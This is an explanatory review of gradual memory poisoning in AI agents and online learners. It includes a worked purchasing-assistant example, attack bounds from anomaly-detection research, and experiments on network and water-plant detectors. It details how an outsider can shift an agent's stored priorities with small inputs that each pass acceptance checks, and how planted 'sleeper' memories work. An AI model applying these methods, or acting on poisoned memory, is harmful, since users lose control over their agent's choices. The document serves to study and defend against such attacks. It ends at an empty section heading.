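# Protecting an AI agent's long-term memory and priorities from gradual manipulation

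## What an agent stores, how it updates, and who can influence it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. It reads files and web pages, calls tools, and acts on the results. The language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, keeps nothing between conversations. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the model as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses, and the agent as what accumulates state around it. Part of that state is persistent memory, the information an agent keeps between sessions and uses in later decisions.

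Persistent memory makes an assistant more useful because its user does not have to keep repeating an address or a standing instruction. It also gives outsiders a target, since a false statement stored in memory can still affect decisions weeks later. Poisoning means supplying inputs chosen to corrupt what a system learns or stores. Gradual poisoning does this with many small inputs, each of which passes the system's checks. It is also called the boiling-frog attack, after the fable of the frog that fails to notice the water warming.

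### Beliefs, preferences and weights

Agents mostly store beliefs about the world (a supplier delivers within two days), the user's preferences (vegetarian food, short answers), and weights on rules, which determine how much one consideration counts against another. The stored preferences and rule weights make up the agent's priorities, which determine what it does when aims conflict.

The first two kinds overlap. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, counts "I live near San Francisco" as an implicit preference because it changes which restaurants the assistant should suggest. An outsider can therefore shift an agent's choices by adding a false fact, without changing any explicit preference.

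Some designs store more than the claim itself. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored belief about the user four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted). The scope field keeps a request for oat milk in one delivery from affecting every later grocery order. The evidence field lets the agent distinguish a preference the user has stated ten times from one inferred from a single purchase.

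The weight an assistant gives each rule is harder to see, because most assistants don't store it as a number such as "price: 0.8". It depends on how the notes are worded and which of them the model happens to follow. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that the agent treats its memory files as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, and may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. Other systems do store numbers. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) uses a memory service called Spark that ranks stored rules by relevance and by a trust estimate, to which agents contribute by reporting whether a rule proved useful. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every stored experience a number for how well things went when the agent used it.

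### Where the memory sits

The simplest store is a folder of text files. In Claude Code, the user writes instruction files, and the agent writes notes for itself about the user's role and working preferences, corrections, ongoing projects, and where to find outside information. At the start of each session, the program loads the user's main instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's notes, whichever comes first. The agent opens the detailed notes only when it needs them.

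A second arrangement is a database searched by similarity. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes the usual steps. The system splits past dialogue into windows, uses a language model to extract the key facts from each, and stores those facts as separate entries. When a question arrives, the system finds the most similar entries and gives them to the model along with the question, so an entry has no effect until a question resembles it. Similarity usually means closeness between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

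Agents also store summaries of past sessions. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, saved items during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since 2025, a background process has compiled a description of the user from many chats, including things the user mentioned in passing and never asked the assistant to keep. The same information can be stored in several of these places. OpenAI warns in its help pages that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and that users may also have to clear the memory summary, stored files and connected apps.

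None of this touches the model's trained weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes inside the network (and which have nothing to do with the weights on rules above). Developers rarely retrain a deployed model, because retraining is expensive and can damage what the model already does well. *MemRL* has a formula that shows how behaviour changes anyway:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m \mid s, M)\; p_{LLM}(a \mid s, m)$$

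The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with memory $M$. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the stored item $m$, and $p_{LLM}$ is the probability that the frozen model takes action $a$ after reading $m$. The function $p_{LLM}$ stays the same for the life of the system, but changing the items in $M$ or the numbers that govern retrieval changes how the agent acts. *Memento-Skills* (2026) also keeps the parameters fixed and confines all adaptation to the memory. A safety test of the model alone, before release, therefore covers only part of what will later determine the agent's behaviour.

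### The update rule

Where a memory holds a number, the simplest way to revise it is

**new value = old value + η(input − old value)**

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a number from 0 to 1. The rule moves the stored value a fraction η of the way towards each new input. At η = 1 every input replaces the old value, and at η = 0 the stored value never changes. Zhang and colleagues use this rule with the reward from a finished task as the input, and *RoMeRL* (2026) applies it to the memories that the agent retrieved for the task.

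Equivalently, the new value is (1 − η) times the old value plus η times the input, so the stored number is a running average that gives older inputs less weight. With η = 0.01, an input loses half its influence after 69 further updates.

A small η protects against noise but slows learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the variance of the stored value is at most η/(2 − η) times the variance of the inputs, which is a third for η = 0.5 and about 0.5% for η = 0.01. The proof assumes that the statistical properties of the task stream stay the same over time, and an attacker who supplies part of the stream breaks that assumption. The average still settles, but on a value that mixes honest and dishonest inputs, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent push in one direction.

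The rule is a simplification for agents whose memory is plain text. Rewriting a sentence is a less gradual change than adding 0.001 to a number, and no one can determine η from a folder of notes. But the present state still depends on the previous state plus a correction, so small corrections add up.

### A purchasing assistant

Consider an assistant that buys supplies for a small company. Real shopping agents keep a fairly rich record. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), for example, describes a profile made up of a meta profile, short-term preferences and a shopping memory. This assistant keeps only one number, the weight on price, which is 0.8, and quality gets the remaining 0.2. The assistant uses each purchase, review or piece of feedback to estimate how much price ought to count, on a scale from 0 to 1, and feeds that estimate into the update rule with η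 = 0.01.

It also has a simple guard that accepts an input only if the input lies within 0.1 of the current stored weight. This maximum distance is the acceptance radius.

An outsider who sells good but expensive products wants to lower the assistant's weight on price from 0.8 to 0.5. Suppose a cheap rival scores 0.9 on price and 0.5 on quality, while the outsider's product scores 0.5 on price and 0.95 on quality. With a price weight of 0.8, the rival's total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the outsider's is 0.59. With a price weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.70 and 0.725, so the assistant, still working as designed, buys the expensive product because of a priority its user never chose. The outsider's product wins whenever the price weight is below about 0.53.

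The guard rejects a direct request for 0.5 because it is 0.3 away from the current weight of 0.8. An input of 0.7 is just close enough to be accepted, and it moves the weight to 0.8 + 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.8) = 0.799. A change this small can alter only purchases that were already near ties. But the guard measures distance from the current weight, so the lowest acceptable input is now 0.699. Displacement is how far the stored value has moved towards the attacker's goal, measured in acceptance radii, and the outsider needs a displacement of three.

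### What the attacker can and cannot do

The outsider in this example has no password and no access to the company's computers. They can put content in web pages, documents, emails and tool results that the assistant will read. They cannot edit the number in memory, change η or the acceptance radius, or retrain the model. They control only a fraction of the incoming data, called the attacker share and written ν. To place an input just inside the radius, they must know or guess the current weight, and a cautious defender assumes that they can.

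Security research on agents uses much the same assumptions. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models an agent working through a sequence of sessions, each of which begins by retrieving from the memory left by the previous one. The attacker alters something the agent observes in a document, message or service, and the agent carries the altered material into later sessions. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) also considers attacks carried by code repositories, product reviews and forum posts. In that paper, an attack is complete only if the content gets into memory, is retrieved in a later session and changes what the agent does. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, also cover stronger attackers: people who talk to the agent as ordinary users, and people who can write directly to the store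 it searches and so do not need to work gradually.

People with commercial motives already try to write to assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to plant a lasting recommendation. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, with the same aim as the seller in the example. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Each attempt relied on a single entry, so the count is good evidence of motive and access but provides little evidence about slow campaigns.

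### Gradual, one-shot and unintended change

The better-known attack uses a single decisive false entry. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies "sleeper" memories, which an agent picks up from an outside document and which then steer a later session. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, quoted in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), describes a false fact or instruction that an attacker plants once and that the assistant may act on weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. For the purchasing assistant, this might be a note claiming that the company has an exclusive contract with one supplier. Such a note bypasses the weight on price, and the acceptance radius doesn't stop it because it only compares numbers. However, the attack leaves one specific false sentence in the store, which a person reading the store can find.

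Gradual poisoning leaves no such sentence, because every input that moved the weight from 0.8 towards 0.5 was a plausible opinion about how much price matters. The harm comes from their combined effect. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent with a cluster of subtly biased memories may drift long before any single entry would trigger a safety classifier. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a security vendor's summary of the memory-poisoning entry in a catalogue of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, also lists "long-term memory drift" from repeated small taints.

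Memories also change when nobody is attacking. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish outside poisoning from two kinds of internal drift: facts that blur as the agent summarises its own summaries, and poor working habits reinforced by repetition. For example, an instruction to buy the cheapest option except for safety equipment can lose its exception by the third rewrite. Experiments by Mao and colleagues, described by Lin and colleagues, found a related error. The agent's notes sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions.

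Slow poisoning and unintended drift can look identical in an agent's memory. Either could move a weight from 0.8 in spring to 0.7 in autumn. Drift does not adapt to a defence, but an attacker who learns the defence's acceptance radius will choose inputs that fit inside it. A check may therefore catch few deliberate changes even if it catches most accidental ones.

### Why not freeze the memory

If nothing could change the weight on price, outsiders couldn't change it, but neither could the user. Lam and colleagues describe agents as facing what researchers on learning systems call the stability–plasticity dilemma. A memory that changes easily lets an agent learn quickly but also lets in errors, while a memory that resists change preserves errors along with correct information.

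Tablan and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from a memory that can change. They ran agents through 97 simulated banking-service tasks, four times each, with the model's trained weights frozen. Agents without a memory did no better on the fourth round than on the first. When the memory received only success-or-failure feedback, the open-weights model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without a memory. With corrections after failures, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without a memory. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

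A memory that is never updated also becomes inaccurate as circumstances change, even if no one tampers with it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who mentions being in Singapore, flies home, and still gets dinner suggestions for Singapore. According to OpenAI's measurements, listed in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a system that keeps revising its memory raised ChatGPT's accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

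Some settings can be fixed in advance. Claude Code lets an organisation put hard prohibitions in a settings file, which the program enforces regardless of the model's output, and a purchasing assistant could store a spending cap in a similar way. But the assistant is supposed to learn the weight on price. A company whose budget has grown may want that weight to fall to 0.5, and its purchases would then lower it by the same rule and in the same small steps as the outsider's inputs.

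## How far many small inputs can move a learner

The number of inputs the outsider needs depends mostly on how the assistant treats old data. Moving the price weight from 0.8 to 0.5 takes about 1,909 inputs if the assistant keeps every estimate it has accepted, but 300 are enough if old estimates fade. Both figures follow from formulas in Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010).

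Centroid anomaly detection is a simple way to spot attacks on a computer network. The detector represents each incoming request as a point in space, stores the average of the requests it has accepted, and flags any request farther from that average than a fixed radius r. Because traffic changes over time, the detector keeps updating the average with each request it accepts. An attacker can therefore get a malicious request through by first sending a series of harmless-looking ones that each move the average a little closer to it. The purchasing assistant is a one-dimensional case, with the price weight as the average and r = 0.1, except that the outsider needs the weight itself to reach 0.5, while the network attacker only needs the average to come within r of the malicious request.

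Kloft and Laskov assume a strong attacker who supplies every new input and always knows both the algorithm and the stored average. An attacker could plausibly know the average, since anyone who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same value. The radius stays fixed. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that attackers could also poison the radius if it were learned from the data.

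### The best single input

Let c be the stored average and x the new input, and suppose x gets a share 1/m in the new average. Then

$$c_{new} = c + \frac{1}{m}(x - c)$$

Write b for the gap x − c. The check accepts the input only if the length of b is at most r. The average moves by b/m, but only movement towards the goal helps the attacker. If θ is the angle between b and the direction of the goal, the gain in displacement is

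$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{|b|}{r}\cdot\cos\theta$$

Neither |b|/r nor cos θ can exceed 1. The ratio |b|/r reaches 1 when the input lies at the edge of the radius, and cos θ reaches 1 when the input lies on the straight line towards the goal. The best input meets both conditions and gains 1/m. An input on the line but only halfway to the edge gains half as much, and so does one at the edge but 60 degrees off the line. An input beyond the edge gains nothing because the check rejects it.

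The formula doesn't depend on the position of c, so a full step now doesn't shorten any later step. Taking the best step every time is therefore also the best long-run plan, as long as m doesn't depend on where the inputs land.

For the purchasing assistant, the outsider's best input is always the current weight minus 0.1. An outsider who stays 0.09 below the weight, to be safe, still moves it at 90% of the maximum speed.

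### A learner that never forgets

Suppose the assistant starts with n estimates and keeps everything it accepts. The first new input is one of n + 1 points in the average, the second is one of n + 2, and so on. After i of the attacker's best inputs, the displacement is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The logarithm comes from comparing the sum with an area. Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, and those areas add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). Solving for i gives the least effort that can achieve a displacement D:

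$$i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

This bound grows exponentially with D. With n = 100 and D = 3, it is 1,909 inputs. Summing term by term gives 1,919, because the logarithm slightly overstates the attacker's progress. The first input lowers the weight by 0.00099, the 100th by 0.0005 and the 1,900th by 0.00005. After 300 inputs the weight is 0.66, and the assistant still buys from the cheap rival.

The exponential result is older than Kloft and Laskov's paper, which gives a new proof of it. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 thesis and to *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model* (Nelson and Joseph, 2006). *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) attributes the result to the points an attacker places early, which add weight to the average and make it harder to move later.

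Barreno and colleagues also consider a learner that retrains in rounds, with any number of new points in each. An attacker who adds every point in one round can move the average at most one radius, because all the points must lie within the original radius and the average cannot move past them. In T rounds, the average can move at most T radii. Moving it a given distance in fewer rounds takes more points. By their formulas, if the learner starts with no honest data, moving the average three radii takes 27 points in four rounds, but only 11 if the learner retrains after every point.

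However, Kloft and Laskov point out that a learner that keeps everything gradually loses the ability to adapt to change. Once the assistant has stored 10,100 estimates near 0.8, a move of three radii takes nearly 193,000 more, even if the company really has changed its mind. The protection is also weakest when the memory holds few estimates. With only 10 stored, an attacker needs 191 inputs to produce the same move.

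### A learner with a fixed window

Now let the assistant average over a window of fixed size n. The simplest version removes one "average" point whenever a new one arrives. That amounts to the update rule from the previous section with η = 1/n, so η = 0.01 corresponds to a window of 100. The best input is the same as before, but its share in the average is now 1/n every time. The gains simply add up:

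$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}, \qquad i = nD$$

The effort now grows in proportion to the distance. For the purchasing assistant, with n = 100, the two learners compare as follows.

| Displacement | Price weight reached | Inputs needed, fixed window | Inputs needed, nothing forgotten (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 100 | 172 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 200 | 639 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 300 | 1,909 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 500 | 14,742 |

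For a goal one radius away, keeping every input less than doubles the attacker's work. The differences are large only when the goal is several radii away.

All 300 inputs pass the acceptance check because each lies exactly 0.1 from the weight when it arrives. The first lowers the weight to 0.799 and the second to 0.798. By the 300th, the weight is 0.501, and the outsider's input of 0.401 lowers it to 0.500. If the assistant had measured distance from the original 0.8, it would have accepted only the first input. The outsider starts to profit after the 271st input, when the expensive product overtakes the cheap one.

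Without the check, the outsider could submit 0 each time and bring the weight below 0.5 with 47 inputs. With the check, this takes about six times as many inputs, but there is still no limit on how far the weight can eventually go.

Forgetting helps the attacker because it keeps every new input equally powerful. The 300th input moves the weight exactly as far as the first, since the window never gets heavier. In the fixed-window learner, each update shrinks the combined share of the original estimates by 1%, so after 300 updates that share is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In the learner that never forgets, the original 100 estimates fall to about 5% of the average only after 1,909 inputs. A displacement of three radii requires roughly the same dilution in both learners (the remaining share is about e^−D for a displacement of D radii). But in the fixed-window learner each update reduces the weight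 of the honest data, while in the other learner the attacker has to add enough inputs to outnumber that data.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. With n = 1,000, the move to 0.5 takes 3,000 inputs, but the learner also takes ten times as long to follow a genuine change of the same size. Their formula describes the worst case, in which only the attacker supplies data. Honest inputs pull the average back, and if they keep getting through, they limit how far the attacker can move it.

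### Choosing which old point to drop

A learner that stores its data points individually has to decide which one to discard when a new one arrives. The update becomes

$$c_{new} = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_{old})$$

and the attacker gains from the distance between the new point and the discarded one. Kloft and Laskov compare removing a random point, the oldest point, and the point nearest to the new one with the "average-out" rule above.

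Removing points at random gives the same result on average. The expected position of a randomly chosen point is the current average, so the expected displacement after i inputs is i/n, although individual runs vary.

Removing the oldest point is no safer, since the attacker knows in advance which point will be removed, and the average can move somewhat faster than i/n suggests. Suppose all 100 original estimates equal 0.8. By the time the weight has fallen to 0.7, the attacker's next input is 0.6, and it replaces a 0.8. This moves the average by 0.002, twice the step under average-out. Calculated recursively, the weight reaches 0.5 after 169 inputs, compared with 300 under average-out.

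Removing the nearest point looks more promising, because an attacker who keeps submitting similar inputs mostly replaces their own earlier ones, and the old data keeps its variety. The attacker can still get round this. Each stored point has a cell, which contains every location closer to it than to any other stored point, and an input that lands in a cell evicts that cell's point. The attacker looks for the input that lies farthest towards the goal from the point it evicts, usually in the corner of a cell. The attacker also has to evict some points early, because once a point's whole cell lies outside the acceptance radius, no acceptable input can remove it, and it holds the average back for good.

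How well the rule works therefore depends on the size of the cells, and this is where the number of dimensions matters. Kloft and Laskov treat the cells as n equal balls of radius ρ packed into the acceptance sphere. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so rᵈ ≈ nρᵈ, which gives

$$\rho \approx \frac{r}{n^{1/d}}$$

For n = 100, ρ is 0.1r in two dimensions, 0.75r in 16 and 0.95r in 100. In high dimensions, even a hundred points are so far apart that an attacker can evict one and still move almost a full radius.

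A simulation by Kloft and Laskov supports this. They drew 100 starting points from a bell-shaped distribution in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, made 500 attack steps in each, and averaged the results over ten runs. The displacement grew linearly in every case. In few dimensions it was similar in size to that of the learner that never forgets, but in many dimensions the learner moved even faster under the nearest-point rule than under average-out. The packing estimate explains why the speed approaches that of average-out but not why it exceeds it. A likely reason is that the attacker can choose which point to evict, and may choose one on the far side of the average.

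For a single number such as the price weight, dropping the nearest point would slow the outsider considerably. It would slow the company too, because its new estimates would mostly replace each other while the old ones near 0.8 stayed in the window. The rule offers little protection for text embeddings, which usually have hundreds of dimensions or more.

### Stored numbers and stored sentences

The linear result applies most directly to agents that keep a number and revise it at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues revise the usefulness score of each stored experience this way, and their update has no acceptance radius, so the size of a step depends only on the reward. Such a score is harder to push than the price weight because the reward comes from how a task turned out, which an outsider can influence only indirectly. It is harder still where only retrieved memories are updated, as in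 *RoMeRL*, because 300 inputs would mean 300 tasks that retrieve the same entry.

User preferences can take this form too. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) describes a system that scores a user's preferred style on five dimensions, including response length and formality. For the numerical dimensions, it blends the average of the last few turns with a running average that gives older turns less weight. Old turns lose their influence in both averages, so neither has the logarithmic protection. The system then turns the scores into words for the model's prompt. For information density, a score from 0.33 up to 0.66 becomes "moderate" and anything higher becomes "dense". A score can therefore drift from 0.9 to 0.67 without changing the prompt, and a further drop of 0.02 then changes the instruction to "moderate".

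More recent theory also assumes a patient attacker but considers learners in general. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives guarantees against an adversary who watches the learner's whole trajectory and picks each corrupted input from an allowed set, such as inputs that an outlier detector would let through. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies how the outcome for learners that face one task after another depends on how often the adversary poisons a task, how large each corruption can be, and whether it shifts the data distribution.

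Much less of the derivation applies when the memory consists of sentences. The formulas require an average, and there is no average of "buy the cheapest" and "buy the most durable". When an agent rewrites its notes, a new sentence may replace an old one entirely or have no effect, so the step size can be anything from 0 to 1 and can change with each rewrite.

The acceptance radius is also harder to interpret for sentences than for numbers. A system can measure the distance between two embeddings, but "always buy the cheapest" and "never buy the cheapest" may be close together and have opposite effects. One accepted sentence could therefore move the learner as far as 300 accepted numbers.

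In another respect, text makes the attacker's job harder. The best input is a particular point in the embedding space, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Kloft and Laskov had the same problem with network requests, where finding the byte sequence that best matches a given point is computationally intractable in general. Their bounds leave out this difficulty and so overestimate what the attacker can do, which they consider the safer error. They also found that an attacker can usually get close enough with moderate extra effort.

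Some agents store both kinds of memory in the same entry. In *MemQ* (2026), each entry consists of a text, its embedding and a number for how valuable the entry has proved. A new entry starts with the average value of the entries that the agent retrieved during the task that produced it. A false sentence recorded during a task that drew on highly rated memories would therefore start with a high rating, without anyone having to raise it step by step.

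## Experiments on slow poisoning of online learners

Researchers have measured gradual poisoning mostly on systems much simpler than a language-model agent. Since 2008 they have attacked traffic monitors, web filters, spam classifiers and a water plant's alarm system. These are all online learners, which keep updating their model from new data while in use. They store numbers, so the results apply more directly to the weight an agent gives to price than to a memory written in sentences.

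### A traffic monitor that retrained every week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that watches for abnormal traffic volumes, such as the flood in a denial-of-service attack. They used recorded traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes that served American universities. The data gave the traffic on 54 links at five-minute intervals. The detector learned what was normal from one week of data and looked for anomalies in the next.

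The detector learned by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions were enough to describe normal traffic closely. The detector split each new reading into a part along those four directions and a remainder, and raised an alarm when the remainder was too large.

A flood along one route adds traffic to a fixed set of links, which pushes the reading in a fixed direction. Normal traffic varies little in that direction, so much of the flood ends up in the remainder. But an attacker who controls one node can spend the week before the flood sending varying amounts of extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route. PCA then treats variation in that direction as normal, and the four directions rotate towards it.

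A network of two links is enough to see the effect. Suppose normal traffic has a variance of 9 on link A and 1 on link B, the two vary independently, and the detector keeps only one direction. That direction is link A. A flood that adds equally to both links lies at 45 degrees to it, and the remainder is sin 45°, or 71%, of the flood's size. Now the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 8 along the flood's direction. The variances become 13 and 5, with a covariance of 4, and the main direction turns by an angle θ, where

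$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 4}{13 - 5} = 1, \qquad \theta = 22.5^\circ$$

The flood is now only 22.5 degrees from the detector's main direction, so the remainder falls to sin 22.5°, or 38%, of the flood's size. If the alarm threshold were half the flood's size, the detector would have caught the flood before the chaff was added but would miss it now.

On clean Abilene data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and chaff averaging 10% raised it to 24%. These figures are for the more damaging of two chaff schemes, which used the node's existing traffic, while the other added chaff purely at random. Giving the detector more than four directions did not protect it.

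In the boiling-frog version, Rubinstein and colleagues increased the traffic by 5% each week for three weeks, which gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Three 5% increases compound to about 16%, so the final volume was not much higher than in the one-week attack, but the chance of evasion was about twice as high. As with the price weight, the standard of comparison moves with the attack, because by the second week the detector has already learned from the first week's chaff. A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, describes the attacker's tradeoff as much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer campaign.

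In *Antidote*, the same group (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) then tested three poisoning schemes and developed a detector to withstand them. It replaces ordinary PCA with a more robust way of finding the main directions in the data. Ordinary PCA relies on variance, which squares every deviation, so large bursts have a lot of influence. If nine readings deviate from the average by 1 and a tenth deviates by 10, the mean squared deviation is 10.9, while without the tenth reading it would be 1. The median deviation is 1 in both cases. Robust methods generally use measures like the median, which a minority of extreme readings can't dominate.

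Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the robust detector was resilient to the poisoning and, when poisoned, raised significantly fewer false alarms than the original. But a median resists manipulation only while most readings are unaltered, and an attacker who makes every reading slightly too high will raise both the median and the average.

### Outlier filters in network coordinates

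The next system, a network coordinate system, had an outlier filter from the start. Such a system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. File-sharing programs such as Azureus/Vuze used one to estimate delays between computers that had never been in contact. The positions depend on what computers report to one another. In 2007, two research groups showed that simple false reports could disrupt several of these systems, and both proposed filters to discard reports that looked like outliers.

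In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012, first presented in 2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues used false reports that changed gradually to defeat the outlier filters protecting a network coordinate system. The attack disrupted the system's map of the network more than the cruder attacks the filters were designed to stop. The researchers concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure such a system.

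In a shared map, unlike in the Abilene detector, errors can spread through machines the attacker has never touched. A computer that has accepted false reports may get its own position wrong and then report that position to others.

### Twenty exploits against a web filter

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on real requests to a web server, of which 2,950 were ordinary and 69 were malicious. The malicious requests covered 20 types of exploit and came from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. In each run, they trained the averaging detector on 250 ordinary requests and set the acceptance radius so that 0.1% of them fell outside it. The simulated attacker supplied every new request and tried to shift the average until the detector accepted a chosen exploit. Whenever a new point arrived, the detector discarded the nearest old one. Kloft and Laskov did not test the other discard rules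 because they considered them too easy to attack.

All 20 exploits got through. Depending on the exploit, the attacker had to replace a number of points equal to 0 to 35% of the original training set, or at most about 88 requests. The average moved at a roughly constant speed, as the theory predicts, but at only about half the speed the fixed-window formula allows. Kloft and Laskov attribute the gap to the approximations needed to turn an ideal point into an actual request.

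The numbers are small because the exploits started close to the boundary. In a separate measurement with 1,000 training requests, they lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it. At half the theoretical speed, a displacement of 0.18 radii requires inputs equal to 36% of the window, almost exactly the highest figure observed. The test therefore confirms the predicted speed over a short distance, but it gives no direct evidence about a campaign as long as the one against the price weight, which has to cover three radii.

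### Final result or every result

In the experiments so far, the attacker needed the learner to be wrong at one moment, when the flood or exploit arrived. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) compares that aim with a more demanding one. In its "semi-online" setting, the attacker cares only about the model at the end of the data stream. In its "fully-online" setting, the attacker tries to maximise the total error over the whole stream, like a seller who wants to win orders all year rather than one large order in December.

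They attacked simple classifiers that sort examples into two groups, using handwritten digits, pictures of footwear, spam emails and an artificial data set. Each stream had 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could alter a limited number of examples, as long as every feature stayed between −1 and 1. Unlike the purchasing assistant's guard, this range doesn't move as the learner changes. The learner's steps stayed the same size, shrank slowly (in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of examples so far) or shrank quickly (in proportion to 1/t). All the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on clean data.

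The final model was easier to corrupt than the whole sequence of models. The most effective attacks on the final model altered examples near the end of the stream when the learner's step size was constant or shrank slowly, and near the beginning when it shrank quickly. Attacks meant to cause errors throughout the stream also worked best when they started early, and in several settings, spreading further alterations along the rest of the stream helped keep the damage in place.

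Attacks that took the order of the data into account outperformed both those that ignored it and those that simply reversed the labels on some examples. The exception was the artificial data set, on which none of the attacks did especially well. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest defending against these attacks by averaging recent models, so that no small group of examples has too much influence on any one decision, but they did not test this.

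In a slow campaign, the attacker's aim matters a great deal. The outsider in the purchasing example needs 271 inputs before starting to profit. That is a serious obstacle for a seller who wants orders all year, but it matters much less to one waiting for a single large order.

### A water plant that resisted, then didn't

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, obtained a very different result. They used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, a scaled-down plant that recorded 51 sensor and equipment values every second for eleven days, with attacks during the last four. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network was trained on normal readings, so it reconstructs abnormal ones badly, and a large enough error sets off an alarm.

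The attacker controlled a sensor and wanted, for example, to report a low water level when the tank was full, so that the plant would keep pumping until the tank overflowed. They knew everything about the detector and when it would retrain. But only readings that raised no alarm went into the retraining data, and the plant's controller and the detector both received the same false values.

Kravchik and Shabtai could not hide any of the ten relevant SWaT attacks at full strength. When they reduced the size of the false readings, four went undetected, with at most two poisoning samples. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of those. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold stopped it. They offer two explanations. Physical laws tie the readings together, and the network was too small to learn to accept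 the attack without also making errors on normal data.

A year later, most attacks on the same plant succeeded. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested seven of the ten attacks. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven, using 1 to 11 poisoning samples. Each sample is a long stretch of false readings, so these counts can't be compared with the 300 single inputs in the purchasing example.

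Two changes in the set-up probably explain much of the difference. One is that the later study used milder targets. In the 2020 study, most of the false readings were far outside the range of the training data, and two attacks had a magnitude of 22.6 on a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1. In the 2021 study, no false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the normal range.

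The attacker also had different information in the two studies. A real attacker who controls a sensor can see its true readings, but the SWaT recordings contain only the false values sent during each attack. In 2020 the researchers had to build their poisoning from those false values. In 2021 they applied the same changes to stretches of normal data, so the true readings were available. This suggests that the 2020 study underestimated what a well-informed attacker could do. The 2021 study may have overestimated it, because in a working plant the other sensors would have started to react to the false readings.

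Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, found similar weaknesses with data from two water distribution systems. They also tested attackers who didn't know the detector's exact design. Poisoning designed for one training procedure still worked against two others in 40% and 28% of cases. Against a detector with a different type of neural network, all 70 attempts failed, although the poisoning reduced that detector's error on the attack by a comparable amount. Keeping the design secret therefore helped, but even the failed poisoning moved the detector closer to accepting the attack.

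### Retraining rules as a target

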